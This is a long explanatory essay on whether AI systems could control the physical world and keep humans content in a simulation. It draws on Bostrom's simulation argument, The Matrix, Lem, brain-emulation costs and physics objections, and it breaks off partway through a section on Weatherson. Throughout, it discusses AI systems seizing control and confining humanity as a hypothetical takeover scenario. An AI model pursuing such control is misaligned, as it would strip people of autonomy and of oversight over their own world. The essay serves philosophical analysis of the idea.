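# Could machines run the world and keep humans in a pleasant simulation?

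## The scenario and where it came from

Philosophers, novelists and AI researchers have described a world in which AI systems run everything physical while people live in a simulation that keeps them content. The best-known example is the 1999 film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in pods and make them experience a simulated city. The idea combines an old philosophical question about how anyone can know that the world they perceive is real with an old theme in fiction, what would become of people once machines did all their work.

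Three conditions define the scenario:

1. AI systems control the physical world, including its power supply, its factories and the hardware on which everything else depends.
2. An artificial environment supplies what people see, hear and feel, all or nearly all of the time.
3. The makers of that environment intend it to please the people inside.

The scenario requires that machines run the world, that people live in an artificial one, and that its makers intend it to please them. People who spend their evenings in virtual reality while other people run the power stations don't meet the first condition. If machines run the economy but people go on living in ordinary towns, the second is missing. An artificial world built for research or out of malice doesn't meet the third. Because that condition concerns only the makers' aim, a world that was meant to be pleasant but turned out badly still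 counts.

### A claim about the present and a forecast

Some people think we may already live in a simulation like this, and others think machines may one day put us in one. The two claims call for different evidence.

The claim that we already live in this scenario builds on the simulation hypothesis, which holds that we are living in a computer simulation. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2003) discusses a similar idea, the "Matrix Hypothesis", which holds that I am, and have always been, connected to an artificially designed computer simulation of a world. Neither hypothesis specifies who runs the computer or whether they wish us well, so anyone who thinks we already live in the scenario must add that AI systems are in charge and that they made this world for our enjoyment. The claim about enjoyment is hard to reconcile with the world as it is. In *Why Make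 a Matrix?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) lists some of the evidence against it: children dying of AIDS, lovers separated by war and poverty, and cancer patients in unbearable pain.

Unlike the claim that we are already in a simulation, the forecast depends on which AI systems people build, who ends up controlling them, and what those systems pursue. It also leaves open whether people would be told about the simulation and asked to consent. If we are already in one, nobody told us or asked us.

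Bostrom's simulation argument holds that one of three propositions is true, the third being that we almost certainly live in a simulation. It follows, Bostrom remarks, that if the makers of *The Matrix* had built a real Matrix instead of making a film about one, they would have had to conclude that they were almost certainly in a simulation themselves.

### How versions differ

In an impure simulation, the inhabitants have biological brains connected to the simulated world from outside, so something has to feed a body in a pod or a brain in a tank. In a pure simulation, the computer simulates the inhabitants along with their surroundings, and they have no bodies anywhere else. Bostrom considers the pure kind more efficient because a builder wouldn't need the "pink gooey pods". But it assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a brain would be conscious, which he reports many philosophers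 and cognitive scientists accept. An impure simulation doesn't need this assumption because its inhabitants have ordinary human minds.

Base reality is the unsimulated world that contains the computer running the simulation. There may be several levels of simulation above it, since a simulated civilisation could build simulations of its own. In that case, the computer in base reality does the computing for all of them.

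Knowing about the simulation is separate from agreeing to it. A person could choose a simulated life and also choose to forget that choice, while a prisoner could know that the sky is a projection. "Hidden" here means only that the inhabitants do not know what produces their world. Their everyday beliefs could still be true, and Chalmers argues that most of them would be for lifelong inhabitants.

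Versions also differ in whether many people meet in one environment or each person has a private one, with characters that the machine supplies.

Escape from a simulation is hard to verify. Bostrom points out that Neo, the hero of *The Matrix*, should never feel confident that he has escaped, because he may have left one simulation for another. For the inhabitants of a pure simulation to leave, the operators would have to bring them into the outside world, for instance by giving them bodies there, since they could not just unplug a cable and stand up.

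Four familiar cases show how far these features can come apart.

| | *The Matrix* | Brain in a vat | Ancestor simulation | Animal reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In control outside | Machines | A scientist | An advanced civilisation | Human keepers |
| Source of experience | A simulated city | A simulated world | A simulated past | Real land behind a fence |
| Intended to please? | The first version only | Usually unspecified | Not as a rule | In part |
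| Inhabitants | Biological | Biological | Simulated | Biological |
| Hidden or known | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hardly applies |
| Chosen or imposed | Imposed | Imposed | Imposed | Imposed |
| Shared or solitary | Shared | Solitary | Shared | Shared |
| Exit | For a few | None | Only if the operators allow it | Only if the keepers allow it |

In the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment, a scientist keeps a brain in a laboratory tank, and a computer simulation sends it the signals that a brain in a body would receive. The brain's outgoing signals feed back into the simulation, so when the brain decides to walk, the simulated body walks. Philosophers use the case to ask what anyone can know about the external world, so the scientist's motives and the quality of life in the tank are irrelevant to their question.

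An ancestor simulation is a simulation of a civilisation's own past, including the minds of the people in it. Bostrom suggests several reasons for building one. Historians in a world where Napoleon conquered Europe might want to find out what would have happened if he had been defeated. Artists might make simulated histories as people now make operas, and tour operators might sell holidays in them. None of these simulations would be built to make its inhabitants happy.

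The animal reserve is the only one of the four that exists, and it involves no simulation. The antelope are real, though the keepers decide how many there are. It belongs on the list because an artificial environment can consist of ordinary matter. In *The Truman Show* (1998), a man unknowingly lives on the enormous set of a television show, surrounded by actors, and AI systems with enough land and labour could build something similar for a whole population. A reserve's keepers are also far more capable than its inhabitants and mean them reasonably well.

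### Pleasure without a world

An AI system with the goal of making people feel good could do so without a simulated world, perhaps by using electrodes or drugs to act directly on the parts of the brain that produce pleasure. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the animals stimulate themselves by pressing a pedal. According to the Polish novelist and essayist Stanisław Lem, some of the rats pressed it for twenty-four hours, as often as eight thousand times an hour.

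A person in that condition would have pleasure and very little else. They would have no beliefs about their surroundings for the machine to make false, and no neighbours whose minds they could wonder about. Most of the questions the scenario raises would therefore no longer apply, leaving only the question of whether pleasure is enough. Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined tank that gives a person any experiences they want, is different because its user seems to do things and meet people.

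Direct stimulation is also an alternative to building a simulated world. Bostrom mentions it as one reason why advanced beings might never build simulated worlds for recreation, since they could enjoy themselves more efficiently by stimulating their own pleasure centres. The same reasoning applies to machines that look after somebody else's pleasure. A builder could combine the two methods by keeping people euphoric in a drab world, but then the world would contribute nothing to their happiness.

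### From Descartes's demon to phantomatics

René Descartes contributed the idea of a total deception. In his *Meditations* (1641), he imagined an evil demon that makes a person's beliefs about external objects false. Some two thousand years earlier, Plato described prisoners who mistake shadows on a cave wall for reality, but those shadows come from solid objects nearby. Descartes's demon needs no objects or machinery, and it does not aim to make anyone happy. Twentieth-century philosophers replaced the demon with a scientist and a brain in a vat, and Hilary Putnam's 1981 discussion made that version standard. Bostrom observes that arguments of this type give no positive reason to believe that we are deceived and show at best that we cannot rule it out.

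The scenario's machinery came from fiction. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Virtual Reality* entry goes back to E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people live in isolated cells and take all their entertainment from a global information network. They depend on a machine for everything, but they know where they are. In Laurence Manning and Fletcher Pratt's "The City of the Living Dead" (1930), future people live wrapped in silver wires that replace their natural sensations with artificial ones and attend to their bodily needs. This is already an impure simulation in outline. Author Wars' *The City of the Living Dead* page lists the story's first appearance, in *Science Wonder Stories*, and reprints in 1940, 1947 and 1969. Aldous Huxley's "feelies", in *Brave New World* (1932), are a milder version, a cinema for all the senses with a passive audience.

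In Arthur C. Clarke's "The Lion of Comarre", published in *Thrilling Wonder Stories* in 1949, the people of Comarre lie asleep while machines give them dreams fitted to their own desires. Clarke added this individual tailoring, and he also added choice, since the sleepers had gone to Comarre willingly. He returned to the theme in *The City and the Stars* (1956), where, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the inhabitants of a static utopia plug their awareness into violent adventure stories for amusement.

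Lem developed the fantasy into a theory in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), where he coined the word "phantomatics" for connecting a person's senses to a machine that produces an artificial reality. He later identified it with virtual reality. Unlike cinema, phantomatics relies on feedback. The machine reads the signals that the brain sends to the muscles and immediately adjusts the incoming sensations, so a person who turns their head sees what is behind them. *From Virtual Reality to Phantomatics and Back* (Livingston, 1996) explains that the machine controls perceptions but not thoughts. It can supply every sensation of standing on the Eiffel Tower, but it cannot directly make anyone believe that they are there.

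That leaves the person free to investigate, and Lem considered how they might test whether their world is real. Suppose you know that a certain drawer in your desk sticks. If it slides open when you get home, you might conclude that you are in a vision and the machine's program left out the fault. But your wife then explains that the carpenter came this morning, which could be true or could be part of the vision. Lem concluded that a person could become highly confident of being in the real world but never certain. "Waking up" would not settle the question either, since a customer might seem to take off the electrodes, pay and walk out into the street while still inside the program.

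Livingston doubts that the illusion could be so complete, because what people see depends on what they already know. One visitor to a room sees a black box, another recognises a CD player, and a third recognises John's old CD player. A machine that supplies only sensations would have to anticipate each person's concepts and memories, and Livingston suspects that perfect phantomatics may be psychologically impossible. The objection is strongest if people enter the machine as adults, with a lifetime of memories for it to match. It is much weaker if they enter at birth, because the machine has then supplied everything they remember.

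Lem also imagined something very close to the whole scenario, a "Superphantomat" to which the population of a planet stays connected for life while automatic devices keep their bodies alive. He called it "a kind of pleasant suicide of a civilization" and judged it impossible because it would last a single generation. Evidently he assumed that people in such a condition have no children. He also thought phantomatic worlds were necessarily solitary, as dreams are. Daniel Galouye's novel *Counterfeit World*, from the same year, avoids both difficulties by making the inhabitants software. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes the novel's receding and potentially endless series of virtual realities.

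### *The Matrix*

Unlike Lem's planet, the world of Lana and Lilly Wachowski's film The Matrix has machines that breed the next generation of humans. Its hero, Neo, believes that he lives in a city in 1999. As Chalmers summarises it, the year is actually around 2199, war has darkened the world, and Neo is floating hairless in a pod with his brain connected to a simulation. Machines grow human beings in these pods and connect them all to the same simulated city. According to the film, they use the human bodies as a power source. Rebels who live outside the simulation offer Neo a blue pill that will return him to his ordinary life or a red pill that will show him the truth. He takes the red one.

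Agent Smith, a program that polices the simulated city, tells a captive rebel that the machines designed the first Matrix as "a perfect human world", free of suffering. People would not accept it, and the machines lost "entire crops". Smith says some blamed the programming, but he believes that human beings define their reality through misery. The machines then built the version that Neo knows, a copy of late twentieth-century life with its ordinary troubles. So the film most associated with this scenario satisfies all three conditions only in its backstory, in an experiment that failed. Smith's theory of human nature is fictional and doesn't show how real people would respond.

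The other character is Cypher, a rebel who has seen the outside and dislikes it. He agrees to betray his friends if the machines will put him back in the simulation, rich and with no memory of having left. In the sequel *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003), the program that designed the simulation says that nearly everyone accepted a later version that offered them a choice, even though they were barely aware of choosing.

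The machines in the Wachowskis' *The Matrix* keep people for their own purposes. In two web novels, *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (2002) and *Friendship is Optimal* (2012), AI systems have the same powers but set out to benefit the humans in their care.

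## Building such a world and what it would cost

A builder could keep people's biological brains and feed them artificial signals, or simulate the brains along with the rest of the world. *Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) considers both options. Robots would look after the bodies of biological inhabitants. Software inhabitants would be easier to modify, back up and reset to an earlier memory, while biological ones would be more likely to remain the same people.

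### Keeping the brain and replacing its signals

An impure simulation depends on the feedback that Lem described, in which the machine adjusts a person's sensations to match the movements they try to make. Designers of virtual reality headsets try to complete this loop in about 20 milliseconds, because a longer delay can make people feel sick. The person's real body also has to lie still. During dreams, the brainstem keeps the body still by blocking most commands to the muscles. A machine would have to maintain that block all day without stopping the person's breathing.

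The amount of sensory data is modest. According to *The restless brain*, about 10¹⁰ bits per second reach the retina, but only about 10⁶ leave it, because each optic nerve has only about a million fibres. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* points to a higher figure. It gives average rates of 13 and 21 bits per second per cell for two groups of guinea pig retinal cells, and a million fibres at those rates would carry more than ten million bits per second. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated roughly ten million for the human eye, which a home internet connection could carry. *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) puts the maximum for all the senses together at about 10⁸ bits per second.

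People are conscious of far less than this, perhaps 100 bits per second. The machine couldn't send only those 100 bits, since it couldn't predict which part of a scene the person would attend to. It could send less detail away from the centre of gaze, where eyesight is poor, as long as it tracked the eyes.

Delivering the signals is much harder than producing them. A headset can supply good sight and sound without surgery, but touch, balance, taste and the feeling of one's own limbs would probably require access to the nerves. Brain implants so far are better at recording signals from the brain than at sending signals into it. Neuralink's device, which the company first put into a patient in January 2024, has 1,024 electrodes and lets paralysed people move a computer cursor by intending to move it. About twenty people had one by early 2026.

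Writing sensations is much less advanced. In 2016 researchers at the University of Pittsburgh stimulated a paralysed man's cortex and made him feel touches on his fingers. In 2021 a team in Spain used 96 electrodes in a blind woman's visual cortex to produce points of light, which let her recognise some letters. The PRIMA chip, which surgeons place under the retina, has 378 pixels, and in a trial published in 2025 it let many people with macular degeneration read again. Full natural vision would take something like a million channels per eye, about 2,600 times as many as PRIMA has and about 10,000 times as many as the Spanish team used.

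Looking after the body is the most familiar part of the job. Hospitals feed some patients through tubes for years. But lying still wastes muscle and bone and causes sores and blood clots. Nobody has kept a healthy person immobile and tube-fed from birth to old age.

### Generating only what somebody perceives

The machine can produce these signals without simulating a whole universe. Bostrom calls simulating the universe down to the quantum level "obviously infeasible" and argues that a builder could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and store distant stars in highly compressed form. Ordinary objects in inhabited places might need continuous simulation, but the machine could generate what an electron microscope shows only when somebody looks through it. But it might have to represent computers inside the simulation down to their individual logic elements, because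 they rely on many unseen steps to produce results that people can check.

Video games already take similar shortcuts. Bostrom (2025) points out in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that they usually draw only what a player's character can see, and that some create new terrain as the player approaches it. AI systems can now generate the scenes too. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a landscape that a user can walk through. It generates 24 frames per second, predicting each one from the earlier frames and the user's actions. When announced, it could keep a place consistent for only a few minutes, and the public version released in January 2026 limited each session to sixty seconds. A lifelong world would need a lasting record of everything its inhabitants had seen. It would also have to show many people the same street from different sides, and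 let them touch and smell it.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder doubts that a program could fill in details on demand without anyone noticing. *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis* (Neukart, Indset and colleagues, 2022) summarises her objection that the program would have to identify the conscious observers, work out what they intend to look at, and supply it quickly without visible inconsistencies. Small-scale events also affect large-scale ones. Climate models, for example, can't compute processes smaller than tens of kilometres, so scientists use approximations, which they can confirm only by checking them against observations.

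In one respect a simulator has an easier job than a climate scientist, because any plausible weather will do if it fits what the inhabitants have already recorded. Bostrom adds that the builder could correct mistakes by editing the memory of whoever noticed them, or by going back a few seconds and rerunning the simulation.

Those remedies work better in a pure simulation, where a machine can rewind a simulated brain and read its intentions directly. It can't rewind a living brain, and editing a living person's memories would require far finer control over neurons than any implant offers. An impure simulation would therefore have to get its details right the first time, unless its inhabitants knew they were in a simulation and didn't mind occasional faults.

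### Computing the brain

Estimates of a brain's computing power differ by factors of thousands. Bostrom cites two methods. One scales up from a piece of nervous tissue in the retina whose function researchers had already reproduced on a computer, which gives about 10¹⁴ operations per second for the whole brain. The other multiplies the number of synapses by how often they fire, which gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷.

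Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than thirty experts and found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses a central value of 10¹⁶ and a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, close to the earlier estimates.

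Carlsmith asked how much computing it takes to perform the brain's tasks as well as the brain does. An AI system could do that without working like a brain. A pure simulation of actual people needs an emulation, a model that reproduces the brain's behavior by reproducing its internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

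To build a brain emulation, researchers need recordings of the neurons at work, a map of the wiring, and a model that fits both. Mapping destroys the brain because researchers cut the dead tissue into extremely thin slices. They have mapped the whole brain of the adult fruit fly, and the cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of one human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace. Recording is further behind. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet captured the individual spikes of more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Researchers also don't know which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

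In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reported estimates of three to eight years for full emulations of fruit fly and zebrafish brains, and probably a few decades for a human one. AI systems would do the research in this scenario, so those estimates may be a poor guide.

The Allen Institute also expects a human emulation to need something like an entire data centre, even though a single modern AI chip can perform Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Memory explains much of the gap. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory capacity and the speed of connections between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for emulating mammalian brains. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* estimates a brain's memory at about 10¹⁵ bytes. With 200 gigabytes of fast memory per chip, one brain would fill about 5,000 chips, even if one of them could do all the arithmetic.

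Past brain simulations have run into storage limits. Carlsmith mentions that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths in his simulation, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the closest thing so far to a model of a whole human brain ran at Fudan University in 2024, with 86 billion simulated neurons on a 14,000-GPU supercomputer.

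Much better hardware seems physically possible. Bostrom cites a design by the engineer Eric Drexler for a computer the size of a sugar cube, excluding cooling and power supply, that would perform 10²¹ instructions per second. That is enough arithmetic for ten thousand brains at 10¹⁷ operations per second each. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations per second. Bostrom estimates that simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, which such a computer could do in one second with less than a millionth of its power. Multiplying a hundred billion lives of fifty years by his figures for one brain gives about ten times as many operations, still a tiny fraction of what the computer could do in a second. He uses these numbers to argue about how many simulated people there may be.

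### An energy budget for one person

The rough estimates below compare how much energy the two designs would use on existing hardware. They assume a chip that performs 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second and draws about 1,000 watts, including cooling.

| | Watts per person | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Body | 100 | About 2,000 kilocalories of food a day |
| Food production | 700 | Today's food system, per head |
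| Life support | 300 | A guess, for pumps, filters, heating and robots |
| Image generation | 1,000 | One chip |
| Total, impure simulation | 2,100 | |
| Computed brain at 10¹⁵ operations per second | 1,000 | One chip |
| Computed brain at 10¹⁶ | 10,000 | Ten chips |
| Computed brain at 10¹⁷ | 100,000 | A hundred chips |
| Computed brain, if memory sets the limit | 5,000,000 | 5,000 chips |
| Average energy use today | 2,400 | World energy supply divided by population |

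The rows for computed brains leave out the surrounding world, which would take more power to simulate. The food figure is based on the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's estimate that the food system uses about 30 per cent of the world's energy, and it excludes the sunlight that falls on crops. If the sky were darkened, as in *The Matrix*, machines would have to grow food under lamps. If plants turn 2 per cent of the light into food and the lamps waste half their electricity, feeding one person takes about 10,000 watts, which undermines the film's idea of using people as a power source.

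With sunlight, keeping a person in an impure simulation would take about as much energy as an average person uses now. Someone in a pod doesn't drive, fly or heat a house. The least certain part of this estimate is image generation. If it took ten chips instead of one, the total would be about 11,000 watts, somewhat more than the average American uses.

Bostrom's view that simulated brains are more efficient than living ones may be right for the advanced technology he has in mind, but it is probably wrong for current chips. A living brain runs on about 20 watts, and the body, its food and its life support together use 1,100 watts. If simulating a brain takes 10¹⁶ operations per second, chips would have to become about nine times more efficient before a simulated brain used less power. If memory is the limit, they would have to improve more than 4,000-fold. A builder that didn't want to wait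 for better chips would keep the bodies, provided it could write sensations into the brain.

### Two objections from physics

Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, argues that the laws of physics make the cost impossible to meet. He starts from the holographic principle, which says that the most information a region can hold depends on its surface area. He then applies a lower limit on the energy it takes to erase one bit, and so to encode the data:

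E = k T ln 2

Here T is the temperature at which the computer gives off its heat and k is Boltzmann's constant. Vazza generously sets T at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang.

He calculates that simulating the visible universe in full detail would take about 10³⁰ times more energy than the visible universe contains. For the Earth alone in full detail, loading the data would take as much energy as converting all the stars of a globular cluster into energy would release, and each further step of the simulation would take about as much again.

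The third case is a coarser Earth, with only enough detail to account for the most energetic neutrinos that detectors have recorded. These particles pass through the whole planet, so Vazza argues that the simulation can't use less detail for the interior. Loading this version takes only as much energy as the Sun radiates in two minutes. But the simulation has to advance in steps of about 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, and even a black hole, the fastest computer that physics allows, would need more than a million years to compute one second of simulated time.

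Vazza concludes that nobody in a universe like ours could run a simulation like the Matrix, though he allows that it might be possible in a universe with very different physical constants. He also concedes that his limits don't obviously apply to simulating a single brain for which everything else is a detailed hallucination. If several people shared the simulated world, he thinks it would again require the full resources as soon as they did physical experiments.

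Bostrom replies that critics are wrong to assume a complete simulation, since the builder only has to make the world look real to the people in it. Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal. In a companion essay, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they object that Vazza asserts without argument that shared worlds take more resources to simulate.

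They are right about the calculation. Vazza works out what it would take to compute the Earth's interior, but people observe neutrinos crossing it only through detector readings, and a machine could supply suitable readings without computing the neutrinos' journey. Nobody has worked out what it would take to keep all such readings consistent with one another, which is the same problem Hossenfelder raises.

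Vazza's limits rule out a simulation that computes fine-grained physics everywhere, but not one that fills in details on demand. This holds whether the inhabitants have living brains or computed ones. The limits matter even less to the forecast, because a world built to please people needn't contain neutrino detectors.

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* that the universe can't be a simulation, however much energy is available to run one. They treat a final theory of physics as a finite list of axioms with mechanical rules for drawing conclusions. Gödel proved in his first incompleteness theorem that any consistent system of this kind that can express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Faizal and colleagues hold that some of these statements describe physical facts, such as the exact microscopic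 state of a black hole. They infer that a complete account of nature must include something no algorithm can supply, which rules out a simulation because any simulation is an algorithm. As support, they cite questions in physics that no algorithm can answer in general, such as whether a quantum system has a gap above its lowest energy level.

The argument is weak where it moves from questions that no algorithm can answer to events that no algorithm can produce. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules. No algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether some other pattern will ever appear, yet a laptop can run the game one step at a time. A universe could work in the same way. Also, people make only a finite number of measurements, each to a finite precision, and a program can print any finite list of numbers.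 Bostrom gives a similar answer to an earlier argument about quantum systems that ordinary computers can't simulate efficiently. He says a simulator could produce the appearances without computing the physics behind them.

If Faizal and colleagues were right, nobody could compute a complete copy of our physics. A pure simulation that only produced appearances would still be possible, unless no algorithm can reproduce human thought. Faizal and colleagues rely on an argument for that limit by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who hold that human mathematicians can grasp truths that no formal system can prove. Many logicians reject the argument, partly because it assumes we can know that our own reasoning is consistent. If Lucas and Penrose were right, a computed brain could not do everything a human brain does, but an impure simulation would still be possible because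 its inhabitants would think with living brains.

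## Whether we might already be in one

If computers can produce conscious minds, simulated people may one day far outnumber everyone who has ever lived outside a simulation. Bostrom's simulation argument uses a calculation to address how we could then know that we belong to the minority outside. The argument makes the simulation hypothesis worth taking seriously, but it gives little support to the idea that machines are keeping us in a world made to please us.

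### The simulation argument

Besides assuming that simulated brains can be conscious, Bostrom assumes that a civilisation with mature technology, which he calls "posthuman", could run vast numbers of ancestor simulations with a tiny part of its computing power. If each simulation contains about as many people as the history it copies, then

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

- f_sim is the fraction of all people with experiences like ours who live in simulations.
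- f_P is the fraction of civilisations at our level that survive long enough to become posthuman.
- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that want to run ancestor simulations and have the means to do so.
- N is the average number of ancestor simulations that each of these interested civilisations runs.
- The 1 represents each civilisation's original, unsimulated history.

Suppose one civilisation in a hundred survives, one survivor in a hundred is interested in running simulations, and each of those runs a million. That averages 100 simulations per civilisation, so f_sim, the fraction of all people who live in simulations, is 100/101, or about 99 per cent. If each interested civilisation ran ten thousand simulations, the fraction would be half, and if each ran a hundred, it would be about 1 per cent.

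Bostrom expects that posthuman civilisations interested in running ancestor simulations would run an enormous number of them. If so, at least one of three propositions is true: almost all civilisations like ours die out before they become posthuman, almost no posthuman civilisation runs ancestor simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

The formula contains no population figures because they cancel out, but they cancel only if the civilisations that run simulations had roughly as many people in their early history as other civilisations did. Bostrom and the mathematician Marcin Kulczycki published a fix for this problem in 2011.

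One more premise, which Bostrom calls the bland indifference principle, connects the fraction to us. If you know that a fraction x of people with experiences like yours live in simulations, and you can't tell which group you are in, your credence (degree of belief) that you live in one should be x. The same rule applies to DNA. If 60 per cent of people carry a certain sequence of junk DNA that has no noticeable effects, and you know nothing else about your own DNA, you should be 60 per cent confident that you carry it.

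The podcaster Joe Rogan spent much of a 2019 interview pressing Bostrom on whether we could simply be living before anyone has built the simulations. Bostrom answers that simulated people can't tell which generation they belong to either. If everyone with experiences like ours guessed that they were living before the simulations, almost all of them would be wrong.

The argument doesn't show which of the three propositions is true. Someone who gives the first two a combined probability of 70 per cent should give roughly 30 per cent or more to being in a simulation. In 2005 Bostrom thought a probability of about 20 per cent was reasonable. He now speaks only of a "substantial probability", partly because giving a number would imply more precision than he has. New evidence could change these estimates. For example, if our civilisation came close to technological maturity without meeting any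 serious danger, extinction would look less likely and the other two propositions more likely.

### Counting kept humans

N can be enormous because copying software takes few resources. Keeping biological humans in tanks would take more, since each needs food and life support. The simulation argument is about simulated minds, so it doesn't directly support a world like that of *The Matrix*. Bostrom makes a similar point about brains in vats, which he says "might be extremely rare compared to the brains-in-crania", in which case we are probably not brains in vats.

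A similar count is possible for kept humans, meaning biological people whom machines keep in an impure simulation. The version below is only an illustration, with invented numbers:

credence = q × sK / (sK + H)

Here q is the chance that an era of kept humans occurs, K is the number of human lives in that era, s is the share of those lives that look like ours from the inside, and H is the number of unsimulated lives like ours.

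Suppose machines keep ten billion people at a time for 100,000 years, and each lives 100 years. That makes a thousand generations of ten billion, so K is 10¹³. Let H be the eight billion people who seem to be alive today.

| Share of kept lives that look like ours (s) | Credence that we are kept humans |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.93q |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.56q |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.11q |
| 1 in a million | 0.001q |

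The credence can't exceed q, and q can't be high unless AI systems are likely to take control of the world, keep billions of people alive and put them in simulations. Within that limit, the credence depends almost entirely on s, the share of kept lives that look like ours. The two groups are equal in size when s is 1 in 1,250.

The formula simplifies a dispute about observer selection, or what people may infer from existing and having the experiences they do. It leaves q unchanged when you notice that your life is an ordinary twenty-first-century one. Some philosophers would raise q, because they favour hypotheses on which more people have experiences like yours. Others would treat you as a random pick from everybody, including kept people whose lives look nothing like ours. Your ordinary life would then be strong evidence against the era existing at all, since very few lives in it would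 be ordinary.

The choice of rule makes a large difference. With q at 50 per cent and s at 1 per cent, the formula gives a credence of 46 per cent. A rule that favours hypotheses with more people like us raises it to 86 per cent, and one that treats us as picked at random from everybody lowers it to about 1 per cent. No calculation of this kind can give a trustworthy figure while philosophers disagree about which rule to use.

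### Suffering as evidence

A world made to please people should not look like ours. According to United Nations estimates, 4.8 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2023. In an impure simulation, the pain of a tumour would be a signal the machine chose to send. Builders who wanted people to be happy would have little reason to send it, so very few of their worlds should contain lives like ours, and s should be small. The value of s is lower still because a world built for pleasure wouldn't need a long and bloody history, and its hosts might well be visible.

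Suffering is hard to explain if we live in a pleasant simulation, because its builders would want us to be happy and would control what we perceive. Bostrom remarks that our world is much easier to reconcile with a creator who is neither perfectly good nor all-powerful, but the difficulty remains even if the builders are neither. Suffering isn't evidence against the simulation hypothesis in general, since historians who simulated the twentieth century to study it would have to include its wars.

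Agent Smith says in *The Matrix* that people rejected a perfect world. Even if human beings do need some misery to believe in their surroundings, they evidently need less than the world contains. In the 2025 World Happiness Report, Finns rated their lives at 7.7 out of 10 on average and Afghans rated theirs at 1.4. Finns show no sign of rejecting reality, so the machines could have given everybody a life at least as good as theirs. Smith's theory also doesn't explain the suffering of newborn babies, who have no picture of the world to doubt.

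Perhaps people chose hardship and also chose to forget having done so. A person who had spent centuries in comfort might want a life with real stakes, much as people now climb dangerous mountains. This reply is stronger than Smith's because it needs few volunteers. If one kept person in a thousand picked a life like ours, the credence would be 0.56q.

But the explanation has to cover everyone in the simulated world, including a child who dies of leukaemia at three. It is hard to see what a volunteer would gain from that life. The child might instead be a character with no experiences, in which case nobody had to choose the illness. So the explanation works best for a fairly comfortable person who mostly hears about terrible suffering, and it works only if many of the people who seem to suffer have no minds.

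The outside world could also be much worse than this one. Machines might have rescued the survivors of a ruined planet, in which case even a flawed simulation would be a kindness. That would explain why people are inside, but the machines could still choose what to simulate, and comfort takes no more computing than pain. The inhabitants' real bodies would still age and fall ill, and the machines might be unable to prevent it. This could explain death, as well as some depression and dementia, which arise in the brain itself. It wouldn't explain hunger or burns, because the machines could leave out those signals.

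A superintelligence might have reasons we can't understand, as a defender could still argue. If so, any world could have been made to please, and we couldn't infer anything about the builders' intentions from what we observe.

Theologians call this difficulty the problem of evil. They ask why a perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow suffering, and many answer that people misuse the free will God gave them. Earthquakes and diseases don't fit that answer, since no human chooses them. Dainton, in *Natural evil*, proposes that simulators chose them. Advanced civilisations will be able to create artificial worlds, and if one of them created ours, its members are to blame for our diseases. The base reality that God made might contain no natural evil.

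*The Omission Theodicy* (2025) groups this idea with two older ones, one tracing natural evil to the sins of the first humans and the other to fallen angels. The philosopher Dustin Crummett, who defended Dainton's solution in 2021, argues that it avoids several problems with the older accounts.

The solution may work as a defence of God, but it can't defend the idea that we live in a simulation made to please us, because it explains our suffering by assuming that the simulators did wrong. The podcast Our Opinions Are Correct makes the same judgement more bluntly, saying that anyone who would trap us in a simulation must be "a total sociopath". The makers of our world could fit that description, but then they would not be the well-meaning machines of the scenario.

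### Evidence that simulated people might lack

Even for simulations in general, philosophers dispute the step from "most people like us live in simulations" to "we probably do". Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, argues against the indifference principle behind this step. He imagines a perfectly rational person called Rat, who stubbed her toe last night while drinking beer, watching baseball and thinking about Bostrom's argument in a rocking chair. Hardly anyone else has had an experience quite like it. Weatherson defines a "suman" as either a human who has had this experience or a simulated person who hasn't.

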